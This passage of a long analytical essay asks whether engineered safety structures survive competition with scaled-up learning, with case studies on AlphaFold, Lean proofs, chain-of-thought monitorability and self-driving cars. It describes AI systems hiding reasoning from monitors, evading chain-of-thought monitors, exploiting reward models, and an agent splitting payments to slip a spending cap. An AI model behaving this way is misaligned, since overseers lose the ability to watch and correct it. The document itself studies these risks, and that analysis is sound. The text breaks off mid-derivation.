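Symmetry is also an unusually favourable case for built-in structure. A reader of Brooks's essay commented that built-in knowledge should exclude incorrect solutions and keep the correct ones. Symmetry does this, because a prediction that breaks it, such as an energy that changes when the molecule rotates, is always wrong. A safety limit, however, also excludes some plans that would complete the task, including safe plans that a cautious gatekeeper can't verify. It could therefore reduce capability even if built-in symmetry keeps its advantage forever.

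### What AlphaFold 3 gave up

Google DeepMind built symmetry into the architecture of AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, but not into that of AlphaFold 3, published in 2024. The developers of AlphaFold 3 used an ordinary network with data augmentation because, according to Brehmer and colleagues, they found no benefit from equivariant designs, which have symmetry built in. The tutorial *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026) lists this and large language models as two prominent cases in which researchers may have seen the bitter lesson in practice. It adds that equivariant networks often need careful tuning and can be hard to train at scale.

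The comparison is also uncontrolled. AlphaFold 3 had a broader task, since it also predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, and its developers changed much else. They still used their knowledge of symmetry, but moved it from the architecture into the training data, as Brooks would have pointed out.

Later experiments help explain why the move worked. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026), Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues trained small transformers to recognise three-dimensional shapes. The networks learned to ignore rotation, shifts in position and changes of size from a limited number of altered copies, and this partly carried over to larger changes than they had seen in training. They struggled much more with changes that distort angles, such as stretching. AlphaFold's network therefore had to learn one of the easier symmetries.

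A network trained with augmentation respects the symmetry only approximately. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) reports that augmentation closed the gap in task performance but never made the symmetry exact. The networks were tiny, so this is weak evidence about large ones, but the difference between approximate and exact matters for safety. A biologist predicting a protein's shape can tolerate a small inconsistency, while an engineer proving that a power grid stays within its voltage limits needs the limits to hold in every case. Competition on average accuracy doesn't reward exactness, so developers may drop it without noticing any loss.

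### Olympiad mathematics

In 2024 Google DeepMind tried two systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, on the six problems of that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. People first translated the problems into formal languages. AlphaProof then searched for proofs in Lean, a language whose checker accepts only valid proofs. The two systems solved four problems, enough for a silver medal, but some solutions took up to three days. A year later, a version of DeepMind's general model Gemini solved five problems within the contest's limit of four and a half hours, reading the questions and writing its proofs in English.

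The formal language had let the 2024 systems practise without human graders. By 2025 a general model could do better without using that language or needing anyone to translate the questions into it. This fits Sutton's pattern, although the later system also benefited from a year of other improvements.

Lean is now less necessary for finding proofs, but its checker is still useful for verifying them. Expert graders had to read Gemini's proofs, which is feasible for six problems but not for thousands of long ones. By 2026 general models could write Lean proofs themselves. The checker becomes more valuable as AI produces more mathematics than people can read.

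### Sorting the safety structures

The table applies the test to the main safety structures proposed so far. For several of them, nobody has compared versions at different scales, so the last column is partly a forecast.

| Structure | What people fix by hand | Effect of more computation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proof checker | The rules of logic | Benefit grows, as AI finds longer proofs |
| Audited world model | A description of one system, such as a grid | AI can draft it faster, but human review doesn't speed up |
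| Scientist AI | The training target and the labelling of data | Accuracy should improve; cost against ordinary models unmeasured |
| LeCun's guardrails | Penalties for unsafe states | Protection may weaken as the planner improves |
| Steerling's concept layer | A list of 33,000 concepts | Cost held roughly steady over a thousandfold range |
| Weight sparsity | A limit on connections | Cost of 100 to 1,000 times; trend unknown |
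| Hand-written workflows | The order of steps | Benefit shrinks and becomes a handicap |

The distinction between encoded beliefs and aids to computation correctly predicts the results for the proof checker and the workflows, but not for the two interpretable designs. Weight sparsity encodes almost no beliefs about any subject, yet it has the largest measured penalty. Steerling depends on a catalogue of human concepts, which is what Sutton would distrust most, but its penalty didn't grow.

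How much a structure restricts the network better explains whether it survives more computation. Sparsity removes nearly all of a network's connections, whereas Steerling can send information through unnamed concepts when its catalogue of named ones is inadequate. Researchers who report that a structure reduces performance only slightly should therefore also report how much information bypasses it.

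As the guardrails show, a safety structure's overhead can stay the same at every scale while the structure protects less, because the system behind it gets better at finding loopholes. The test therefore has to measure both overhead and whether the structure still works, but almost all published measurements are of overhead.

### Coded rules and trained principles

Rules are the oldest safety structure. Developers can now either write a rule in code or write a principle in ordinary language and train a model to apply it.

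Anthropic introduced a method of the second sort, constitutional AI, in 2022. The developers write a list of principles, and the model uses them to criticise and rewrite its own answers, then trains on the improved versions. An AI, instead of people, judges which of two answers fits the principles better. In deliberative alignment, which OpenAI published in late 2024, a reasoning model learns to recall the relevant part of a written policy and work out how it applies before answering.

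Suppose a developer wants to stop a chatbot from helping people make nerve gas. A coded filter might block every message that contains "nerve gas". It would block a history student's question about Iraq's use of nerve gas in the Iran-Iraq War and let through a request from a chemist who names only the ingredients. More computation won't improve the filter. A model trained on the principle "don't help anyone make weapons that could kill many people" can tell the student from the chemist, and a more capable model can usually do this better.

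Trained principles therefore look like a clear case of the bitter lesson applied to safety. People still write the rules, but the system learns how to interpret them. A 2026 Econlib essay argues more generally that human insight has moved from encoding intelligence directly to shaping and constraining learned systems.

But developers give up certainty. The same essay discusses a model by the economist Joshua Gans, in which larger AI systems get better on average but still fail unexpectedly on tasks that look similar to ones they do well. Users can't tell from benchmark scores where those failures are. An AI model might apply its principle correctly in thousands of ordinary conversations but fail to apply it when someone phrases the request as a poem, and nobody can find this out in advance by reading the weights.

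Code is better than trained principles when the limit is exact. If a company doesn't want its purchasing agent to spend more than $1,000 a day, a few lines in the payment system will enforce that limit whatever the agent has learned. But if the rule limits each payment instead of the daily total, an agent trying to buy a $5,000 machine could pay in six instalments, and a more capable agent is more likely to find this workaround. Developers can combine the two methods, using code for limits on money, files and network access, and trained principles for everything that requires judgment.

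### Safety methods that improve with computation

The essay *The Sweet Lesson* concludes from Sutton's argument that solutions to AI safety should get better with more computation. One of its examples is deliberative alignment, because a model that reasons for longer may follow its policy more reliably. Another is debate, in which two AI assistants argue, and a longer exchange should give people more confidence that the assistants are being honest. A third is AI control, which plans for the possibility that a model is working against its developers. One team tries to make the model cause harm undetected, another tries to stop it, and more rounds give a better estimate of how often an attack would succeed.

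The essay says theorists should work out what each method would converge to with unlimited resources, and experimenters should check whether real systems are close to that limit. For deliberative alignment, a central unknown is whether the model adopts the written policy or learns shortcuts that only make it appear to.

One reader replied that reinforcement learning from human feedback also improves with computation, but only up to a point. If developers keep training a model to score well on a reward model, its score continues to rise, but the true quality of its answers eventually falls because it learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes. A larger reward model delays this, so extra computation helps safety only if enough of it goes to the reward model.

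Researchers already use the term "scalable oversight" for extending human supervision to systems more capable than people. Many of these methods also improve with more computation, but their designers have usually hoped for this without saying so.

The requirement is sensible but too weak, because a safety method can improve and still fall behind. Suppose a company's agents attempt 1,000 harmful actions a year and a monitor misses 10% of them, so 100 get through. With ten times the computation, the monitor misses only 5%, but the company runs ten times as many agents, which attempt 10,000 harmful actions, so 500 get through. To keep the number at 100, the monitor would have to miss no more than 1%, a tenfold improvement for a tenfold increase in computation. In the experiments on symmetry and molecules, the same increase reduced error by a factor of only about 2.5, even on the steepest curve.

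## Readable reasoning under competitive pressure

A safety property that depends on a network's design is much harder to restore than a checker that a developer has deleted from an agent's workflow. The leading models already have one such property, because they write out much of their reasoning in a chain of thought that people and other programs can read. Developers trained models to reason in text to solve harder problems, not to make them safer, but monitors could search the same text for signs of cheating or deception. The most capable design therefore included this safeguard at no extra cost. If a cheaper design reasons less in text, developers will have to spend more to keep the safeguard, which will test the premise that they choose whatever is more capable or cheaper.

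### Why models reason in text

A transformer passes each token upward through a fixed stack of layers. If it has 100 layers and each performs one step of a calculation, it can do at most 100 steps in sequence before it writes the next token. Later tokens can draw on what the lower layers worked out earlier, but a result from the top layer can return to the bottom only as a written token. If a puzzle needs 1,000 steps that each depend on the last, the model has to write at least nine tokens along the way.

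*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), from Google DeepMind, cites earlier work showing that written reasoning is a necessary part of the computation when a task is hard enough. A model can do an easy task, such as a short sum, without writing out any steps. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a way to measure how much sequential reasoning a design allows outside readable text.

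A looped transformer can do more of this unseen reasoning because it feeds the output of a block of layers back into the same block before it writes a token. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small model that runs the same 22 layers twice, so it has the depth of a 44-layer network but stores only 22 layers of weights. Raschka thinks the alarm about looping is exaggerated, since two loops do roughly the same thing as a network twice as deep.

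He is right about two loops, but the number of loops can grow. An ordinary network needs new weights for every extra layer, while a looped one gets deeper by running for longer. With 50 loops, Nanbeige's 22 layers would allow 1,100 steps, and a network trained to use them could solve the 1,000-step puzzle without writing anything before the answer. Researchers have also proposed latent reasoning, which could remove the limit altogether by having a model carry its reasoning forward as internal states instead of text.

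### The request from 41 researchers

In July 2025, 41 researchers, including staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, warned that developers could lose the ability to read their models' reasoning. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), they called this ability a unique but fragile opportunity for AI safety. They acknowledged that monitors would miss some misbehaviour, so they asked developers to use other safety methods as well and to "consider the impact of development decisions on CoT monitorability".

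This request was mild because it didn't rule out any design. A company could consider the impact, decide that a cheaper model was worth it, and still have done what the researchers asked.

*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) describes what developers would need to base a safety case on a model's written reasoning. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The model would have to keep its reasoning legible, or developers would have to train another model to translate it. They would also need to show that the model can't cause a catastrophe without writing its reasoning down.

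Checking a model's chain of thought is inexpensive. The Google DeepMind paper includes a prompt that lets any capable language model grade a chain of thought on legibility (whether a reader can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer).

### The price of a readable model

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced 13 tests across 24 environments. In one kind of test, researchers add a hint to a question, and a second model, the monitor, reads the first model's reasoning to judge whether the hint changed its answer. The main score, which *Monitoring Monitorability* defines, multiplies the share of real cases the monitor catches by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero.

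Most leading reasoning models were fairly easy to monitor, and easier when they reasoned for longer. Monitors that read the chain of thought did much better than those that saw only actions and answers, and their accuracy improved faster with additional effort. This is a good result by the earlier test of which structures survive more computation, because the safeguard benefits from computation too.

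Larger networks do more computation per token, so more of their reasoning can happen without appearing in the text they write. OpenAI trained a series of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of 100, then compared them at equal ability. A small model that reasoned at length could nearly match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra cost of running the small model and its slight loss of ability a "monitorability tax".

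Suppose the large model uses ten units of computation per token and writes 1,000 tokens, while the small one uses one unit per token and writes 20,000. The small model's answer takes 20,000 units instead of 10,000, so the customer pays twice as much and may wait longer, but the monitor has 20 times as much text to examine. OpenAI trained each model only once and measured ability only in mathematics, science and coding, so the tax on other work could be quite different. It wrote that developers might have to accept such a tax as models improve and take on higher-stakes work.

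Looping could put developers who keep reasoning readable at a greater disadvantage. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future...*, mentions studies in which looped transformers matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. A developer that refused to use looping would then need two to ten times as much computation for the same performance. If this applied to training as well as running the model, the compute-penalty formula gives a delay of about five to 17 months. However, these studies compare two kinds of network, so a developer deciding how much written reasoning to give up would still need to compare hidden and written reasoning on long tasks with the same total computation.

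Kahn points out another commercial attraction of hidden reasoning. Rivals sometimes train their own models on a leading model's output, including its chain of thought, and they can't copy reasoning that the model never writes.

### GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026 the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had used looping in part of GPT-6 Astra. According to Kahn, OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited its use to keep the model's reasoning legible. Their reply nearly confirms the report, although the monitorability section of OpenAI's system card mentions only "architectural changes". *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* guesses that the model uses three or four loops.

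Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Other critics worried more about the precedent than about Astra itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, who also worked at OpenAI and later led the *AI 2027* forecast, told the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that other developers might go further even if OpenAI didn't. He urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard with precise technical limits. Unlike the 2025 request, such a standard would make it clear when a company had broken it.

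OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a "substantial decrease" in how well Astra's reasoning can be monitored compared with previous models. Most of the decline from GPT-5.6 Sol came from shorter chains of thought that left out evidence the monitor needed. When both models wrote at length, the gap mostly closed. Astra can also do far more without written reasoning. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task it can handle this way may have grown about tenfold.

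OpenAI also measures controllability, a model's ability to follow instructions about how it writes its reasoning, such as to avoid a certain word. A low score is reassuring because a model that can't change how it writes its reasoning on request probably can't disguise it. In chains of thought about 1,000 tokens long, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed such instructions 1.7% of the time, Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%.

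Researchers had little warning of this. In March 2026, OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk at that point. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes the study behind that conclusion, in which reinforcement learning reduced controllability by more than a factor of ten. That trend looked as if it would protect readable reasoning, but it reversed within six months, when Astra's controllability rose during reinforcement learning.

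OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that architectural changes don't explain the rise in controllability, but *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* expresses doubt that looping played such a small part. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*, Tomek Korbak, first author of the 2025 paper and by then an OpenAI researcher, attributed the wider loss of monitorability to more intelligent models. He added that this kind of monitoring "has no good substitute now".

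OpenAI released Astra because its tests showed that the model was more likely than Sol to respect security and safety restrictions. In one of these tests, which simulated coding work inside the company, Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour. But OpenAI identified misbehaviour in that test by examining the chain of thought, so some of the improvement could be because Astra's reasoning was less revealing. Tests that checked only what the models did also favoured Astra, which is stronger evidence that its behaviour had improved.

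OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model, calls preserving monitorability "a core goal of the research program". In the system card, OpenAI promised not to accept further degradation "beyond a limit" without new ways to demonstrate that good behaviour carries over to new situations. Gizmodo noted that OpenAI didn't say how it would define the limit. Without a number, outsiders can't tell whether a later model has crossed it.

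### OpenAI's account in November 2026

*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026), which OpenAI published on 10 November, examines how much a model can do without written reasoning and how well it can control what it writes. Base models that predict text better can do more without writing down their reasoning, and some architectural changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over what it writes. The researchers call both measures imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor as developers scale them up. Inc. Russia, reporting on the study, adds that in some tests the models with more control were no better at avoiding detection.

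The study partly supports OpenAI's critics, since architecture does affect how much reasoning a model can do unseen. It doesn't contradict OpenAI's September statement, which was only about controllability. However, OpenAI also found that controllability rose together with the ability to work without written reasoning, so the two effects may be hard to separate. The finding about better base models matters more for competition, because every developer tries to improve its base model, and the study suggests that this alone makes written reasoning less necessary.

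OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published eight days later, explains where the measurements fit into its process. The company evaluates monitorability during training and again before deployment, and a model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. Monitors cover all internal uses in which a model has tools, and most other settings. OpenAI says its new requirements slow down releases.

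They didn't stop the decline. GPT-6.2 Astra came out the same month. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI's finding that in some tests the model was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Monitors that also saw its actions could still catch particular kinds of sabotage. OpenAI may therefore have stayed within its undefined limit, but its monitors now depend less on the reasoning and more on the actions.

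Readable reasoning also depends on how developers give rewards. If they reward a model for how its reasoning looks, it may learn to write reasoning that looks good whatever it is doing. OpenAI once gave such rewards by accident. It concluded that the mistake probably had no substantial effect on monitorability, and built a system to detect such mistakes. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* found that the evidence removed about 80% of the concern added by the accident. Avoiding this mistake takes care but little computation, so competition is less of a threat here than to the choice of architecture.

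Outsiders will soon be able to check some of OpenAI's claims. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes agreements OpenAI signed in November with four independent assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt to work against the company. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it cannot request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable.

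Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who had co-written the 2025 paper. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* reports that the three had raised concerns about whether people could still follow the models' reasoning. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information and that it did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns. The researchers dispute its account.

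### How a free safeguard weakens

OpenAI's conduct doesn't fit the premise that developers always choose capability or price. If its researchers' account is accurate, the company used less looping than it could have, and it doesn't currently plan to offer customers a version of Astra that writes no reasoning. Both decisions probably put it at some disadvantage, though nobody outside the company can say how much. But it didn't delay Astra until monitorability recovered. The trade OpenAI described in 2025 would also require Astra to reason at greater length, but it didn't, and at medium effort it wrote much less reasoning than Sol.

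Written reasoning made models more capable, and it is becoming less informative because better networks can do more without it. This loss also differs from the one predicted in the argument against engineered safety structure, where a safeguard holds a system back until developers remove it. A company can lose written reasoning as a safeguard simply by continuing to improve its models, without ever deciding that safety isn't worth the money, but it would have to decide to pay to keep it.

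The prediction that competition will eliminate readable reasoning hasn't come true yet. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can conceal the reasoning a hard task requires, so monitoring still works best on tasks that take a model many steps of reasoning. But models can do a growing range of tasks without written reasoning, and some of those tasks could be dangerous.

The evidence also comes mostly from OpenAI over about a year, and no rival has yet forced the company to choose between using heavily looped models and losing customers. If another developer offered a heavily looped model of equal ability at half the price, OpenAI would have to copy the design, find savings elsewhere or accept a disadvantage to preserve its monitoring. It might also invoke the clause about competitors in its Preparedness Framework.

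## Modular and end-to-end designs in self-driving cars

OpenAI hasn't yet had to choose between its monitoring and its customers. Self-driving car companies have argued over a similar choice for years, and cars with different designs now compete for passengers in some of the same cities. American regulators require the companies to report crashes, so there is also a public record of failures.

### What an engineer can inspect

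A modular car divides driving into perception, prediction, planning and control. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) cites Stanley as an example, the car that won the 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge, a desert race for driverless vehicles. Perception commonly reduces each moving object to a three-dimensional box, and the later modules work with the boxes. If the car brakes for no apparent reason, an engineer can check whether perception reported a pedestrian who wasn't there or the planner braked unnecessarily for a real one. *Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) lists this ability to find the root cause of an error as one of the design's main advantages. The engineer can also try to prove that the planner will behave safely as long as the boxes are accurate.

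But a box leaves out information. It can record a cyclist's position and speed but not that she has just looked over her shoulder, which suggests she is about to turn. If the perception module doesn't pass this on, later modules can't recover it.

An end-to-end car, which learns the whole path from camera images to steering and braking, can learn to respond to the cyclist's glance even if no engineer thought of it. But when the car brakes for no reason, there may be no list of objects to check. *A Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Motion Planning and Control* (2021) makes essentially the bitter lesson's argument for accepting this drawback: any module that can't improve with data will eventually hold back the whole car.

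### Mobileye's rule for a safe distance

Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology, wanted a safety standard that people could check mathematically. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) calls this standard Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) explains that the rules permit assertive but not aggressive driving, and are meant to prevent all accidents if every car follows them.

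One rule sets the minimum distance to the car ahead. It assumes that the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can, while the rear car keeps accelerating until it responds and then brakes only moderately. The minimum distance is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B,

or zero if the result is negative. Here v is the rear car's speed, u is the front car's speed and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car accelerates at a rate of at most a before it responds, then brakes at a rate of at least b. The front car brakes at a rate of at most B.

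Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (about 45 mph). The rear car responds in half a second, a is 2 metres per second squared, b is 4 and B is 8. Before it responds, the rear car covers 10.25 metres and speeds up to 21 metres per second. It then needs another 55.1 metres to stop, while the front car stops in 25. The minimum distance is therefore 40.4 metres, or about two seconds of travel at 20 metres per second.

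The rule doesn't depend on how the car chooses its route, so it can act as a gatekeeper for a learned planner, much like the switching rules for verified backup controllers. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a machine-checked proof that cars following a formal version of the rule don't run into the car ahead. The researchers also turned the model into code while preserving the proof, and used monitors to check whether simulated cars behaved as the model assumed.

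The guarantee still depends on the numbers people choose. If the front car can actually brake at 10 metres per second squared, it stops in 20 metres and the safe distance is 45.4 metres, so a car following at the 40.4 metres the rule requires could hit it. A higher B prevents this but leaves a longer gap, which other drivers will use to change lanes. The rule also can't protect against a vehicle the perception system has missed. A car that uses RSS therefore needs a component that locates other vehicles, even if a network does everything else.

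Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors treated cost as a second requirement. They warned that if safety engineering was too expensive for millions of cars, self-driving would become a niche academic subject. They were trying to keep the alignment tax low from the start. The second half of their paper describes a system meant to meet both requirements.

### How the companies moved towards learning

Tesla used to build its system from explicit modules, but Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that it scrapped its old code in favour of an end-to-end design. Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, has said that the modules were much easier to debug but that "codifying human values was really difficult". For example, passing a delivery van that blocks a narrow street means crossing the centre line, and whether that is reasonable depends on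 the view ahead, the oncoming traffic and how long the van is likely to stay. A programmer would have to weight each of these factors, whereas a network can learn the trade-off from examples of people driving. Wayve, a British company, trains a single transformer-based model for the whole driving task and argues that this model can adapt more easily to new cities.

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, has moved in the same direction but kept more structure. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls the industry's early collections of specialised modules "modular spaghetti" that became impossible to maintain at scale. The company now prefers a few large models and wants data, "rather than brittle human priors", to determine what is relevant. This view is close to Sutton's, but Waymo also rejects a pure end-to-end system as a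 black box. Its head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, told Axios that even the best AI models still hallucinate (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026).

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a compromise between modular and end-to-end designs. The parts of Waymo's model exchange learned numerical summaries and are trained together, as in an end-to-end system. The model also produces an explicit description of objects and the layout of the road, which Waymo uses to check the car's plans, run simulations and grade its driving. This avoids the problem with MuZero, whose jointly trained parts didn't have to represent anything a person could read. However, the planner also receives the learned summaries, so the explicit description may not fully explain its decisions. Steerling has the same problem because some of its concepts are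 unnamed.

A separate validation layer examines every path the model proposes and blocks any that would exceed a physical limit or risk a collision. Waymo describes the layer as independent and "non-negotiable". But the layer is based on AI, so it isn't the short, provable checker that advocates of guaranteed safe AI want. It may also be less independent than Waymo suggests, because the component that generates the car's paths also produces signals for validating them. If that component overlooks a fallen motorcyclist, the planner and the validation layer could both fail. The layer probably catches fewer mistakes than a fully separate system would, though it can still stop many plans that conflict with what the car has perceived.

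### Waymo's crash record

Waymo publishes a comparison of crash rates between its cars and human drivers. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The human benchmark comes from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the same areas. Waymo excludes freeways from the benchmark and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. The comparison includes crashes that weren't the Waymo car's fault.

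| Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

The first row represents about three crashes, compared with 58 expected from the benchmark. Waymo raised the human rate for all injuries to account for crashes that people don't report to the police, but made no such adjustment to the other two rates. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96%. Rear-end crashes, which can happen even to a car that keeps a safe distance, fell the least, by 48%.

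This is strong evidence, even though it comes from Waymo, which benefits from it. Waymo's method has passed peer review, and outsiders can reproduce the results from public data. But the benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars, so it doesn't show how Waymo compares with a sober person in a new car. The cities have little snow, and Waymo couldn't adjust for the time of day. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also point out that the cars travel only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped.

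The design has also had failures. CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* (2026) reports that Waymo had to recall more than 1,200 cars in 2025 because faulty software caused them to hit chains, gates and other barriers. In January 2026, one of its cars struck a child who ran out from behind a parked SUV. Waymo said the car had slowed from about 17 mph to under 6, and the child had minor injuries.

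### Tesla's much smaller record

On 22 January 2026, Tesla began removing safety monitors, the employees who rode along in its robotaxis. According to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a critical analysis of federal data, the driverless cars covered nearly 2 million miles through September and had 24 reported crashes. Another 19 crashes happened with a monitor on board.

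That is about one driverless crash every 80,000 miles, but the figure can't be compared with human crash rates because robotaxi companies have to report even slight contact, while most human drivers never report minor scrapes to the police. The same mismatch casts doubt on an earlier estimate by the news site Electrek, repeated by Fortune (2026), that Tesla's monitored robotaxis crashed almost four times as often as human drivers. Most of the crashes were also slow, with a median speed of 1 mph before impact and a maximum of 29 mph across all 43 reports, according to UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight US crashes in two months* (2026), which cites Electrek.

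Tesla's own figures look much better, partly because of which injuries it counts. Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026) describes a report in which Tesla claims no injuries in 3.1 million driverless miles up to 18 October. Tesla includes an injury only if the robotaxi made the first contact, so it left out a crash in which another vehicle pushed an SUV into a stopped robotaxi and someone in the SUV went to hospital. Tesla also left out a crash that this rule doesn't obviously exclude. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* summarises a federal report from September about a robotaxi that hit a pothole in Dallas at about 29 mph. One passenger said they had sought medical care, and the report lists the outcome as a minor injury with hospitalisation.

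Even a perfect record over 3.1 million miles would be weak evidence about serious crashes. At the human rate in Waymo's comparison, average drivers would have about 0.65 serious crashes over that distance, and a 52% chance of having none. Tesla's mileage is growing quickly, but the new total is hard to use because it may include supervised driving, as Kothari notes when reporting the company's December 2026 claim in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*.

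The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which collects these crash reports, is also examining Tesla. In September NHTSA (2026) opened an audit of how Tesla certified the Cybercab, a robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals, under federal safety standards. In October it began evaluating a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones. Opening these cases doesn't mean the agency has found a defect, and the audit concerns the vehicle's certification more than its driving software.

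### Why the crash data can't settle the argument

Waymo and Tesla differ in more than architecture. Waymo combines cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light, while Tesla relies on cameras. In heavy rain or fog, radar may detect a stopped car that cameras miss, whatever the architecture. Waymo also gives its cars detailed maps, so their software can focus on what has changed. The two companies' cars also drive on different mixes of streets and at different speeds.

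The companies also use remote workers differently. Motorhead found five crashes in which a remote worker was driving the Tesla, three of them since the cars went driverless. In four of the five, the car had stopped or couldn't continue by itself before the worker took over. More than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox, another robotaxi company, included no crashes with a remote worker driving. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* explains that remote workers at other companies typically advise the software instead of driving. Remote drivers may therefore have caused some of Tesla's crashes and helped some of its trips end safely.

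A fair test would use the same car, sensors and maps, and run the car with and without the explicit objects and the validation layer. Waymo could do much of this in simulation. Comparing crash totals from two companies can't separate the effect of the validation layer from the other differences between them.

### Which design is winning

The history of self-driving cars supports the bitter lesson in one respect, which is that people no longer write most of the rules that connect a car's sensor data to its actions. Waymo and Tesla both abandoned collections of hand-designed modules, and Wayve built its system around a single learned model. Even the safety check in Waymo's system now relies on learning.

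But Waymo, which kept explicit objects and a separate check, is far ahead in driverless service. Quartz put its total at over 220 million miles through March 2026, so its cars drove about 50 million miles in three months, many times what Tesla's driverless cars had covered by October. This counts against the claim that engineered safety structure always makes a product uncompetitive. Waymo's system is better described as a learned core with a separate check, though the check may not be why Waymo leads. The company has also worked on the problem for more than 15 years and has a wealthy parent company.

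Waymo could still lose its lead. According to Axios, the open question is whether self-driving will remain a long, expensive effort in which Waymo benefits from its head start, or whether better AI will let newer rivals catch up. If cheaper cars with end-to-end systems became as safe as Waymo's, Waymo would have to justify the cost of its extra structure.

### Why general AI may turn out differently

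A robotaxi company needs permission to operate. Motorhead notes that Waymo and Zoox can offer paid driverless rides in California, while Tesla can't. NHTSA can also take defective cars off the road. A company can't make money from a cheaper car without a permit, so it has commercial reasons to build a system whose safety it can demonstrate. Developers of general AI can sell most of their products without a comparable licence.

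Car accidents are also easy to count. A crash has a time, a place and often a police report, and human drivers provide a benchmark. At Waymo's rate, a fleet has an injury crash about every 1.5 million miles, so developers can detect a bad design fairly soon. There is no similar record of how often AI agents give subtly harmful advice or hide what they are doing. The most serious failures of general AI may also be so rare that a dangerous system looks perfect until one occurs.

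Driving is unusually well suited to safety checks because engineers can state a safe distance in metres, and a car in trouble can often slow down and stop. An agent that writes software or advises a government has no equally clear limit, and stopping halfway through a job may itself do damage.

Once a car drives safely and comfortably, passengers also gain little from a planner that is ten times better, so the company can give up some performance to add a safety check. Buyers of general AI may keep finding uses for more capability, in which case they would lose more from the same trade. Driving is therefore better evidence about AI products with a fixed job and a measurable failure rate than about a race to build the most capable system possible.

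## Whether a temporary advantage would be enough

A safe design for very powerful AI might have to compete for only a few years, whereas Waymo has to stay competitive for as long as people want taxis. Some researchers expect a critical period in which the design of the first very powerful systems largely determines the outcome. A safe design that led until the end of that period would have served its purpose, even if an end-to-end learned system overtook it later. Sutton grants that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term, so his lesson doesn't rule out such a lead, but the lead might end before the critical period does.

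### When the curves cross

Suppose each system's error falls as a power of the computation C that goes into it, measured in units of today's amount. The end-to-end system has an error of A_e × C^(−α_e) and the structured system an error of A_s × C^(−α_s). Today C is 1, so A is simply today's error. The structured system starts ahead, because A_s is smaller than A_e, but it gains less from added computation, because α_s is smaller than α_e. The errors are equal when

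A_e × C^(−α_e) = A_s × C^(−α_s).

Dividing both sides by A_s × C^(−α_e) gives A_e / A_s = C^(α_e − α_s), so the curves cross at

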